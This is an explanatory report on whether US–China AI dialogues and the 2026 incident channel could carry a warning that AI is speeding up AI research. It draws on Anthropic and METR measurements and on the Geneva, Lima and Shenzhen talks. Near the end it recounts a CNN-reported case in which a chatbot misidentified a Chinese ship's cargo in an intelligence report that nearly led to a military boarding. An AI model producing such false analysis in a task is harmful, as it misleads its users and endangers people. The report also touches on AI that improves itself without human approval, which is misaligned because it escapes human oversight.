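# US–China AI dialogues as channels for a warning about AI acceleration

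## What is an acceleration warning, and what must a channel do to carry it?

An acceleration warning is a message from one government to another that AI systems are speeding up AI research enough to matter for security. The United States and China are the pair most likely to need one, because their companies build nearly all of the most capable systems. Since 2019, officials, former officials and scientists from the two countries have met in several forums to discuss AI risks, and in September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a bilateral channel for AI incidents. Whether any of these could carry such a warning depends on what it would contain, who would have to send it and who would have to answer.

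An acceleration warning would be about AI research automation, the use of AI systems to design, train and test new AI systems. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides that work into generating research ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Automation can cover a little of this (a model suggests hypotheses) or all of it (teams of artificial researchers run the whole process). It could speed up progress through a feedback loop in which AI systems find software improvements that produce more capable systems, which then find further improvements. Many copies can work at once, around the clock, as long as there is computing power to run them. The main limits Chan and colleagues identify are a shortage of computing power and the difficulty of fitting AI tools into real work. In March 2026 they thought at least some speed-up was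 plausible but called the evidence for the stronger scenarios limited.

### Why tell a rival?

Faster research brings dangerous capabilities sooner, including those that bear on weapons of mass destruction, possibly before anyone has built the defences. Governments and other institutions do not speed up to match. An early warning gives a government more time to prepare, so it would want to receive one. It is less obvious why the other government would want to send one.

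One reason to send a warning is that the sender may want to slow down, but not alone. A public statement on pacing AI development, which Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark reprinted in full, describes every company and country as under intense competitive pressure not to slow the acceleration unilaterally. A government that wants more time therefore needs its rival to believe that there is a reason to slow down. Another reason is fear of being misread. A rival's intelligence service might notice tightened secrecy at a laboratory, or a sudden jump in hacking ability, and conclude that an attack was coming. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a similar reason for talking to Beijing, saying the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

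A government also has strong reasons to stay silent. If AI is speeding up AI research, the country where this happens first holds an advantage that may compound, and a warning gives the other country reason to spend more, spy more or copy the method. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up, which makes any talk of cooperation harder. So a government will send the warning only if it fears the acceleration, or a misreading of it, more than it fears what its rival would do with the news.

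### How fast is AI research speeding up?

The most detailed recent evidence concerns one American company, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a prototype index of how much of the company's research is done by AI. The index uses a scale developed by the research group Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", a model completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led under 1% of the company's AI research in February 2026 and 26% in August, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, and it had not reached AL5 in any area Anthropic measured.

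Anthropic rated itself, using Slack messages and other internal records. It also concedes, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, that the industry has no standard method for such measurements and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work carries risk. The 26% is also hard to read as an alarm because it measures Claude's share of the work rather than the speed of the work. If Claude leads the easier quarter of the tasks and people remain the bottleneck on the rest, the research as a whole may hardly move faster.

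In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic described its research as significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without it, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The safety document released with Claude Opus 5.5 in September gave a speed-up of 1.5 times or more, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

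The newest figure comes from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR examined internal data and interviewed staff at Anthropic, and on 5 November it published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary, its central estimate is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI probably accounts for most of the increase.

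METR's "twice" and Anthropic's "not yet twice" are compatible because they measure different things. Anthropic compared the pace of its research with what the pace would be without AI. METR compared recent progress with earlier progress, whatever the cause. Suppose the pace has doubled, as in METR's central estimate. If AI accounts for just over half of the rise, the pace without AI would be a little under 1.5 times the earlier pace, so AI multiplies it by a little over 1.3. If AI accounts for the whole rise, the multiplier is 2. The interval around METR's estimate is wide enough to extend this range at both ends.

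Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted many of METR's conclusions but added that it is hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up the work. By his account, METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, but that the pace could by default increase further. ETV Bharat reprinted his post in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

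Earlier evidence was weaker. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 relied partly on a staff survey, which METR (2026) judged in May to provide little evidence about the level of risk because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's previous research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers of this sort. METR also objected that the report's argument did not account for the possibility of a large acceleration well before full automation. A government that waited for full automation before warning anyone might therefore warn very late.

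### How a warning differs from an accident report

The incident channel of September 2026 is for serious incidents, and the experts VOA interviewed about it mostly had accidents and attacks in mind. Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy, suggested that an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave the example of an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Such events happen at a particular time and have a victim, who can raise the alarm even if the developer stays quiet. Australia's government, for instance, said that an OpenAI agent had breached one of its health data portals.

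An AI acceleration happens over a period rather than on a particular day, and it has no victim to report it, so somebody has to decide when it is fast enough to report. Even people with access to the same confidential data disagree about that. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but called it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, read the later assessment as showing that Anthropic had also passed the threshold it calls "dramatic acceleration". Two rival governments, each with its own data and reasons for suspicion, would find it much harder to agree on a threshold.

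The evidence is also confidential. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." McCandlish said that revealing what drives the speed-up would give others a roadmap for going faster. A government drafting a warning would face a sharper version of this trade-off, because the details most likely to convince a sceptical reader in Beijing (or in Washington, if the acceleration were Chinese) are largely the ones that would help that reader catch up. Sending only a multiplier for the speed-up is safer, but the reader could easily dismiss it as a boast, or as a trick to make the other side slow down.

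A government that reports an acceleration also tells its main competitor that it has pulled ahead, and roughly by how much, whereas one that reports an accident admits an embarrassing failure.

Some of this is already public, and officials in Beijing can read METR's assessment. In an official warning, a government would also vouch for the finding, perhaps share some of the evidence that the public version leaves out, and ask what the two sides should do about it.

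### The six steps

For the warning to have any effect, six things have to happen in order.

1. Someone notices. This will probably be a person inside a company, or an evaluator whom the company has let in, because public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out.
2. The government learns of it. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments build systems for confidential reporting, possibly in the form of industry-wide totals that expose no single company.
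3. The government decides to tell the other side, in spite of what the message gives away.
4. It sends the message, through a channel that exists and that the other side recognises as official.
5. The right person receives it, meaning someone who understands what a doubling of research speed implies, or who can quickly find a colleague who does.
6. That person can reply and act: ask questions, get the news to the leadership, and have a say in what happens next.

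The first three steps take place inside the sending country, where a diplomatic forum can do little about them. A government can't use a hotline to pass on what its companies haven't told it. Triolo made the same point to VOA about accidents, saying that each government would first need a domestic system that obliges major companies to report. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other and find technical staff to run the channel. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes the available evidence as almost wholly dependent on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. CSET also thinks that the most extreme accelerations may be hard to detect or rule out in advance, so the first step could fail even at a company that is looking for them.

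The last three steps depend on the channel. As of 17 November, public statements about the newest channel did not say who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

A warning that must pass through this many steps can easily fail even when each step is fairly reliable. If each step worked four times in five, independently of the others, the warning would get through only about a quarter of the time. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a forum that does one step well may still be of little use.

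### Kinds of forum, and how to test them

Diplomats classify such forums by who takes part. Track one means official talks between governments. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that Chinese and American teams held such talks in September 2026, discussing AI during trade consultations. Track two means unofficial talks between scientists, scholars, former officials or company staff who do not speak for their governments. The best-known example on AI is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between leading Chinese and Western scientists, who have jointly declared AI systems that improve themselves without human approval a red line. In track 1.5, officials join the unofficial participants, but in a private capacity. A track two meeting may include the people most likely to notice an acceleration but nobody who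 can act on it, while track one can easily have the opposite problem.

Trust is one of three properties that decide how useful a forum would be for a warning. It means that each side believes the other uses the forum in good faith and can be given sensitive information there. Signs of trust include participants disclosing something that was not already public and giving substantive answers to each other's questions. The readouts, which are the summaries each government publishes afterwards, can also provide evidence. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, while China's Xinhua news agency reported that Xi had called for the two countries to keep AI under human control. These accounts, as given in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*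 (2026), overlap but do not match. Matching readouts would be weak evidence of trust on their own, since two governments can agree on wording without sharing any information.

A forum has access if it connects people who know of an acceleration with people who can act on it. The signs of access are that each side has named a contact point supported by technical staff, that at least one participant has first-hand knowledge of what happens inside a leading AI company, and that participants brief their leaders when they get home.

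A forum has continuity if it keeps meeting and responding through political quarrels and changes of government. Two signs are that meetings take place on schedule and that the next session has a date. A harder test is whether anyone responds during a crisis. Frequent summits are weaker evidence of continuity than they seem. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, but The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* quotes Trump promising an absence of problems "as long as you and I are in charge", which ties good relations to the two men being in office.

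The forums since 2019 include all these kinds except a well-documented track 1.5 series on AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts on the September 2026 agreement.

| Date | Forum | Track | Purpose or status |
|---|---|---|---|
| From October 2019 | Brookings Institution–Tsinghua University dialogue | Two | AI and national security |
| From October 2023 | IDAIS | Two | Extreme risks from AI |
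| November 2023 | Biden–Xi meeting, Woodside, California | One | Agreement to hold government talks on AI |
| May 2024 | Geneva talks | One | AI risk and safety |
| November 2024 | Biden–Xi meeting, Lima | One | Human control of decisions to use nuclear weapons |
| May 2026 | Trump–Xi meeting, Beijing | One | First of the year's leaders' meetings (The Straits Times) |
| September 2026 | Talks between the two countries' trade teams | One | AI alongside trade (China Daily) |
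| September 2026 | Trump–Xi meeting, Washington | One | AI Dialogue and incident channel agreed; next exchange due by November (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*) |
| 19 November 2026 | Trump–Xi meeting, Shenzhen | One | Human control of AI (Rediff) |
| December 2026 | Trump–Xi meeting, Miami | One | Expected at the G20 summit (The Straits Times) |

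## What happened at the Geneva talks of May 2024, and what came of them?

The first official US–China meeting devoted to AI took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed to such talks six months earlier, at their summit in Woodside, California, but had settled almost nothing about them. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) has one sentence on AI, about the need to address the risks of advanced systems through government talks. The two leaders welcomed a new working group on illegal drugs and named the military talks that would resume, but they did not specify the format or date of the AI talks, or the rank of the officials who would attend. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023) was equally general, and analysts at the Carnegie Endowment (2023) called the agreement a "modest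 deliverable".

Xi may have wanted more than that. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), he and his foreign minister, Wang Yi, seemed serious at Woodside about setting up a channel for AI emergencies, a kind of red phone. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that both men accepted the need for cooperation in principle but felt much less urgency than the Americans. Wang and US Secretary of State Antony Blinken agreed in Beijing in April 2024 to hold the talks, according to BusinessLIVE's *US, China to discuss AI risks* (2024).

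### What each side planned to discuss

On the Friday before the meeting, senior US officials tried hard to lower expectations in a briefing to reporters. Breaking Defense's *US, China will meet in Geneva this week to discuss ‘AI Risk’* (2024) reports that they described an exchange of views on the technical risks of AI, with no particular deliverables and no joint statement. They also ruled out joint research and any negotiation over "technology protection", a term that covers measures such as the controls on selling advanced chips to China. The officials did think it "worth opening a channel for communication", and Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024) quotes one of them limiting the scope to risk and safety, with an emphasis on advanced systems.

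The two sides disagreed about the subject of the meeting before it began. China's foreign ministry announced a wider agenda, listing the technological risks of AI, global governance and "other issues of respective concern", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024). The last item left room to discuss the chip controls, which the Americans had just said they would not negotiate.

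The US side had not planned to produce an agreement at Geneva, so it would be unfair to call the talks a failure for lacking one. They can fairly be judged on whether the two governments compared their views of the risks and whether they opened a channel that either could use later.

### Who was in the room

Tarun Chhabra and Seth Center led the American delegation. Chhabra was senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council (NSC), which advises the president, and Center was the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology. They brought officials from the White House, the State Department and the Department of Commerce, according to the American readout, the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024).

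Yang Tao, who headed the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, co-chaired for China. Geopolitechs, a newsletter that translated the Chinese readout, gives his name and the other bodies that took part:

- the Ministry of Science and Technology
- the National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy
- the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates the internet
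- the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology
- the Communist Party's Central Foreign Affairs Office

The American readout has the same list. The Japan Times (2024) counted roughly nine officials on each side.

A common explanation for what went wrong is that the two delegations were mismatched. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Scott Singer (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment writes that the Americans brought technical experts to talk about the most extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* also describes a mismatch, but says the meeting focused on military uses of AI, a claim that neither readout supports.

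The official lists complicate this explanation, because four of the six Chinese bodies have a stake in the technology through their work on science, industry, the internet or economic planning. But a ministry's name does not show whether it sent an engineer or someone from its international office. The choice of leaders is more consistent with the mismatch. Karman Lucero pointed out in an August 2024 commentary for Project Syndicate that Chhabra and Center both worked mainly on emerging technology. Yang's department, by contrast, handles relations with a region.

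The delegations could have passed an acceleration warning to senior officials fairly directly. Chhabra worked for the NSC, which Sullivan ran, and the party office on the Chinese side belongs to the body through which Wang Yi coordinates foreign policy. But neither government listed anyone from an AI company, where an acceleration would first become visible, or from its defence ministry.

### The two readouts

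Each government published its own account. The Chinese account appeared first on the WeChat blog of Yang's department, then in English on the government's website as CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024).

| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | Candid and constructive | In-depth, professional and constructive |
| Subjects | Each side's approach to AI safety and risk management | AI risks, global governance, AI's role in economic and social development |
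| Main message | AI must be safe, secure and trustworthy if people are to enjoy its benefits | The United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI |
| Complaint | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" | US restrictions on China in the field of AI |
| Further contact | The US affirmed the need for open lines of communication | Both sides would carry out what the presidents agreed in San Francisco |

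Both governments said they had discussed risk and described the mood in similar words, but each also used its readout to accuse the other. The US accused China of misusing AI, though PBS noted that the White House spokesperson did not explain what misuse she meant. China's complaint was easier to understand, since Beijing had long objected to US chip controls. Officials from the Commerce Department, which administers those controls, attended the talks.

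Both governments said little about what would follow the talks. Only the United States affirmed the need to keep lines of communication open. China said it was ready to strengthen communication with the international community, "including the U.S.", which is a weaker commitment than agreeing to respond when the United States contacts it. Neither government promised a second meeting, named a contact point, listed the risks they agreed on, or agreed to tell the other about a dangerous development.

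### What participants said later

In a radio interview, WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026), Center said the Americans took the presidents' mandate seriously while the Chinese, though courteous, "decided to play for geopolitical advantage". Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that a large US delegation arrived with high hopes but was soon disappointed. The Chinese officials dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls.

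The "high hopes" are hard to reconcile with the cautious press briefing, although officials often hope privately for more than they promise. The reaction to runaway AI matters more, because this seems to be the closest the talks came to the subject of an acceleration warning. American officials raised the danger, and their Chinese counterparts treated it as theoretical.

The Americans disagree about why the Chinese seemed uninterested in AI risks. Sullivan thinks the lack of interest was sincere. In his view, the Chinese were less convinced than Americans that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any intellectual task a human can) was close or decisive, so they saw misalignment and loss of control as abstract and not very relevant to how China was using AI. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubts that Beijing was really so uninterested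 or ignorant of the risks. The newspaper mentions his doubts alongside an older pattern of China claiming to be behind and winning concessions for it. Center's account also suggests that the Chinese had tactical reasons.

A government considering a warning would want to know which explanation is right. If Chinese officials were sincerely unconvinced in 2024, better evidence could persuade them, and there is far more evidence now. If they were bargaining, they might understand a warning and still treat it as an opening bid. Even if Sullivan is right, the problem would remain, because he also said that Chinese officials regard any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap.

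Developments since then fit Sullivan's explanation slightly better. Center himself now sees more researchers in China taking the risks seriously, and a leadership that talks about safety a little more openly. Singer points out that Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute, has built its own tests for extreme risks, with results that Jack Clark of Anthropic described as similar to his company's. This looks like people changing their minds as the technology improved. But Center also thinks that China's capable new models have given it confidence, and a more confident government may just be bargaining differently. All the named participants are American and served in the administration that arranged the talks, so their agreement about Chinese motives is weaker evidence than it would be if a Chinese delegate shared it.

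Reports also conflict on nuclear weapons. The Japan Times reported that officials on both sides stressed a shared wish to avoid a nuclear war triggered by a computer. A month later The Washington Times (2024), paraphrasing Chhabra, reported that during the Geneva talks China had rejected limits on AI in its nuclear forces. Both reports could be accurate, since a government can fear an accidental war and still refuse to accept an American rule.

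### Why no second round followed

In June 2024 Chhabra still described the Geneva talks as ongoing. He told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that they were a venue for exchanging views on risk and a way to have a channel open "if and when that becomes useful and needed".

Sullivan went to Beijing in late August and spent 14 hours in meetings, including one with Xi. In the White House's *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan in Press Conference* (2024), he listed "work towards another round of AI safety and risk talks" among the subjects discussed, but gave no date. He was much more definite about military contacts, announcing a call between the American and Chinese regional commanders. When a reporter asked what he hoped to achieve before Biden left office in January, he named counternarcotics and military communication and did not mention AI.

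The second round never took place. Xiao Qian, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, confirms in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* ("China and the US should jointly advance AI safety") that the two countries held no official AI dialogue in the two years after May 2024 (Xiao, 2026). The two presidents agreed in Lima in November 2024 on human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they did so at a summit rather than in the AI dialogue.

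Sullivan's account suggests two reasons. Before January 2025, he says, Xi and Wang saw AI risk as a long-term matter. The American election probably made waiting more attractive, because any format agreed with Biden's officials might have lasted only a few months (this is an inference; Sullivan declined to characterise Chinese views of the election). After the election, he urged Donald Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue. Its members took a more laissez-faire view of AI, he recalls, and "didn't seem particularly interested in it."

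In the month of the Geneva meeting, RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, warned that a Trump administration might suspend the talks. Helen Toner of CSET said the test of the talks would be whether they continued, a comment that *U.S. and China Seek AI Agreement* quotes from the Associated Press. The talks did not continue, so they failed that test.

The interruption lasted about 28 months. It came at a bad time, because Claude's share of Anthropic's research rose sharply between February and August 2026, while the two governments were holding no AI dialogue.

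### Was the meeting worth having?

The talks arguably produced nothing of substance. Geopolitechs summed up the Chinese readout as very limited consensus with no material outcome, and participants have said nothing since that contradicts this. By American accounts, the Chinese delegation would not engage with the risks the Americans had come to discuss. There was no second round under Biden, and Trump's officials did not continue the talks.

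In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) makes the best case for the talks. He admits that Geneva produced no significant results, but calls it an important step and says the two sides identified critical areas of risk that needed more work. Neither he nor either government's readout lists those areas, so outsiders cannot check how far the two sides named the same risks.

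The Lima statement may be a sign of progress. If China did reject limits on nuclear uses of AI in May, as The Washington Times reported, it had changed its position by November. But Sullivan also says the statement took more than a year to negotiate, so work on it had started by the time of Woodside, well before May. The Geneva talks were at most one stage in that negotiation.

Another, less friendly argument for such meetings is that they help a government learn about its rival. According to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, former US officials told the South China Morning Post that AI talks give Washington insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. At Geneva, the Americans learned that Chinese officials in 2024 would respond to talk of runaway AI by talking about chips. Exchanging risk assessments can be useful even when one side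 doesn't think the risk is real, because the other side can then prepare better evidence for the next meeting. But Beijing can read the former officials' argument too, and a delegation that suspects the other side of collecting intelligence will disclose less.

The Geneva talks probably had some value as a first exchange, but hardly any as a channel for warnings. Suppose that in September 2024 an American company had told the White House that its models were suddenly doing most of its research. Chhabra could have tried to reach Yang Tao, whom he had met once. Yang would have had no agreed procedure for handling the message and no named technical colleague to consult, and his side had recently called the subject academic. He might still have passed the message to Wang Yi's office, which could not have happened before Geneva. Even this limited connection lost its American side a few months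 later, when the officials who had made it left with the Biden administration.

### The second "first" dialogue

In 2024 the Chinese government called Geneva the "first meeting" of an intergovernmental dialogue, which implied that more would follow. In May 2026, when both governments were alarmed by Anthropic's Mythos model, Trump and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Those talks took place in September, and China's commerce ministry described them as the "first" dialogue on AI, according to a state television headline that appears alongside Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will the US–China AI dialogue in November discuss?"). American journalists used the same word, including Roytburg (2026) in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. A few weeks earlier, Xiao had called the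 coming talks a restart.

The ministry may have meant only the first talks in a new format, or the first with Trump's officials. Even so, a continuous forum would have held its second meeting in 2026 and could have built on the minutes of the first.

Different parts of each government are now in charge of the talks. In 2024 the White House and State Department met a delegation led by China's foreign ministry. In 2026 the two countries' trade teams discussed AI. China's commerce ministry announced the result in Beijing, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent explained the purpose in Washington. China's foreign ministry is still involved, since its spokesperson announced the May agreement, but it no longer seems to lead.

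The new arrangement has one clear advantage over the Geneva meeting, which ended without setting any dates and wasn't part of a process that would bring the delegations back together. The September talks accompanied the eighth round of the two countries' trade consultations, so the people involved already met regularly and had other reasons to keep doing so. Chinese negotiators also told Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to state television, that the two sides planned to take up specific questions in November.

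Trade officials are less obvious recipients for a message about AI research than Chhabra or China's science ministry would have been. They also negotiate over tariffs and technology restrictions, which took over the conversation in Geneva. If a trade dispute stops the consultations, the AI talks could stop too.

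## What have the leaders agreed about human control of nuclear and military decisions?

The official AI dialogue lapsed after Geneva, but the two countries' presidents have since agreed twice that people should stay in charge of decisions to use force. In Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed to this for nuclear weapons. In Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to something similar for other military decisions, at least according to the American account. Neither agreement concerns AI research, but they are the closest the leaders have come to a common rule on AI, so they give some idea of how a warning about AI acceleration might be received.

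### The Lima statement

In Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House readout. That sentence doesn't mention AI, but the sentences on either side of it say that the leaders want to address the risks of AI systems and to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". Sullivan explicitly linked the agreement to AI when he briefed reporters that day, and Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024) did the same.

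China's official summary of the meeting made the same point, according to Dawn. WUTC (2024), a public radio station, noted that China had never made such a statement before. After Geneva, the two governments had been unable to agree on a main message.

Sullivan said little about how the two sides had reached the agreement. In the White House's *On the record press gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), a reporter suggested that China had refused a few months earlier to sign a Seoul conference document ruling out the use of AI in nuclear launches, and asked what had changed. Sullivan replied that he couldn't speak to China's decision-making. When another reporter asked whether China's position had changed, he said only that there had been no such agreement at Woodside and now there was one, and left the press to "fill in the gaps".

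The United States had publicly committed itself in 2022 to keeping a human involved in any decision to use nuclear weapons, so it gave up nothing in Lima. China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, but that promise does not cover who or what would make the decision. If the reports about Geneva and Seoul are right, China turned down limits on AI in its nuclear forces in May 2024, declined to sign a similar text in the autumn, and accepted the principle of human control in November. It may have changed its mind, or it may have preferred a sentence agreed between two presidents to a document that other countries had drafted. The long negotiation that Sullivan described suggests that the Chinese side had at least some objections.

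### What the statement leaves out

The same American readout is much more specific about illegal drugs and military contacts than about AI. It mentions exchanges of information about new substances and China's decision to control 55 dangerous synthetic drugs. It also names the military meetings that had resumed and says both leaders wanted them to continue. The passage on AI refers to a "candid and constructive dialogue" but doesn't say when the two governments will next meet for it or what they will tell each other.

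The statement also leaves "human control" undefined. A president who reads the evidence and orders a strike clearly has control, but this is less clear if he has only a few minutes to approve a plan that one AI system has drawn up, based on a warning that another has interpreted. The statement covers the decision to use the weapons but not the analysis that leads up to it.

This omission matters because the analysis worries some Chinese experts. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that The New York Times reviewed more than 100 Chinese studies and found that military researchers fear American AI could help find and strike the country's nuclear missiles. The United States could build a system that tracked every Chinese launcher and still comply fully with what Biden and Xi agreed, as long as the president made each launch decision.

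The statement doesn't provide for verification, and neither side could check whether the other was complying. *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) ("What exactly did China and the US discuss about AI?"), an essay republished by the Chinese technology site Huxiu, points out that inspectors and satellites can count nuclear warheads, whereas companies keep the inner workings of their AI models secret. A nuclear command system would be even more secret, so an outsider could hardly tell whether its software advised the commander or effectively made the decision.

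No body was responsible for following up on the statement. The AI dialogue might have done so, but it never met again, and China had suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control four months before Lima. The statement also didn't require either government to tell the other if it later automated part of its nuclear command. This is the most important omission for an acceleration warning, because without a promise to disclose, either government could stay silent without breaking a commitment.

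### Was it a cheap promise?

The statement may have been easy to make because neither government wanted to give up control of its nuclear weapons, and leaders have strong reasons to keep that control even without an agreement. Sullivan came close to conceding this when he told reporters that nobody had been about to hand nuclear weapons over to AI and that he saw no imminent risk of it.

Sullivan answered that "you need to start somewhere". He was concerned about the longer-term risk that two nuclear powers with advanced AI would be unable to agree on almost anything about nuclear weapons or AI. He hoped the two countries could build on this easy principle to reduce nuclear risks and work on AI safety, but he said he was not projecting further steps and had received no assurance that Trump would carry out the agreement.

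The statement shows that the two countries could agree on an AI risk, which was in some doubt after Geneva. If China really had refused similar language twice, accepting it in Lima also meant abandoning a position it had defended. But the statement is weak evidence that either country would accept a rule that interferes with something it wants to do, and sending an acceleration warning would require a country to give up far more than agreeing to the statement did.

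The time it took is also discouraging. The two governments needed more than a year to agree on one sentence that didn't require either to change its behaviour. Claude's share of Anthropic's research rose sharply within six months. If officials waited until they noticed such a change before negotiating a duty to report such changes, the negotiations would probably take longer than the change.

### The Shenzhen understanding

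Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, Treasury Secretary Bessent told the business channel CNBC that their agreement on military AI was one of the main achievements of Trump's trip to Asia, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He said the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". "SI" is the Trump administration's abbreviation for "super intelligence", its name for AI. Bessent then said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later in the interview that no "major military operation" should be launched without a person involved.

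These versions differ in scope. A rule about any military decision would cover a drone choosing a target, or software deciding which radar signal to pass on to an officer. A rule about major operations would leave both to the machine, as long as a person had ordered the operation. Bessent's wording is also weaker than Lima's, because a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it, for example by watching a screen and having the power to object.

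VOA reported that the understanding did not appear in any written statement released after the talks, so those statements cannot show which version is right. TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* reported that neither government had explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it, and that the two sides still had to decide which operations counted as major.

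The Chinese account of the meeting differs from Bessent's. Xinhua reported that Xi called for the two countries to keep AI under human control. This is broader than Bessent's version because it isn't limited to military matters, but it is less of a commitment because it describes something Xi called for, not something both presidents accepted. The two accounts are compatible, and Xi may well have agreed to what Bessent described. But anyone raising the issue with a Chinese official after Lima could point to a sentence the Chinese government had endorsed, whereas after Shenzhen they could point only to a television interview with an American finance official.

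Trump's comments do little to clarify the position. He said that he and Xi had discussed AI and that both wanted regulations, according to a Fox News report cited by Mint, but VOA quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation". He may favour national rules and reject international ones, in which case an understanding with no text, monitoring or institution would suit him.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that unless the two sides define which decisions must stay with people, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever AI recommends. China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its adversaries do. Liao also said that experts still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or escalate a war. A case from the spring of 2026 comes close to being one.

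### The Chinese cargo ship

During the war with Iran that spring, an intelligence report circulated across the US military saying that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The report was wrong, and an AI chatbot had helped to write it. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported this for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

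Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* sets out CNN's account of what happened:

1. An analyst at a US special operations command used a chatbot to examine intelligence about the ship, including information about its manifest from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii.
2. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and misidentified the cargo.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, and the officials who received it treated it like any other.
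4. The military prepared to intercept the ship. Two sources said that armed personnel were getting ready to board and that aircraft were already in the air.
5. Shortly before the operation, officials looked at the report more closely, discovered that AI had helped to produce it, and stopped.

One source told CNN that the false report "almost started a war". This may be an exaggeration, since a boarding need not lead to fighting and all four of CNN's sources were anonymous. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's request for comment. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The Times of Israel's *US nearly raided Chinese ship after AI falsely flagged ‘nuclear’ cargo* says the report had the parts going to Iran, while the agency story carried in NDTV's *How A Faulty AI Report "Almost Started A War" Between US, China* says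 CNN did not specify the ship's destination.

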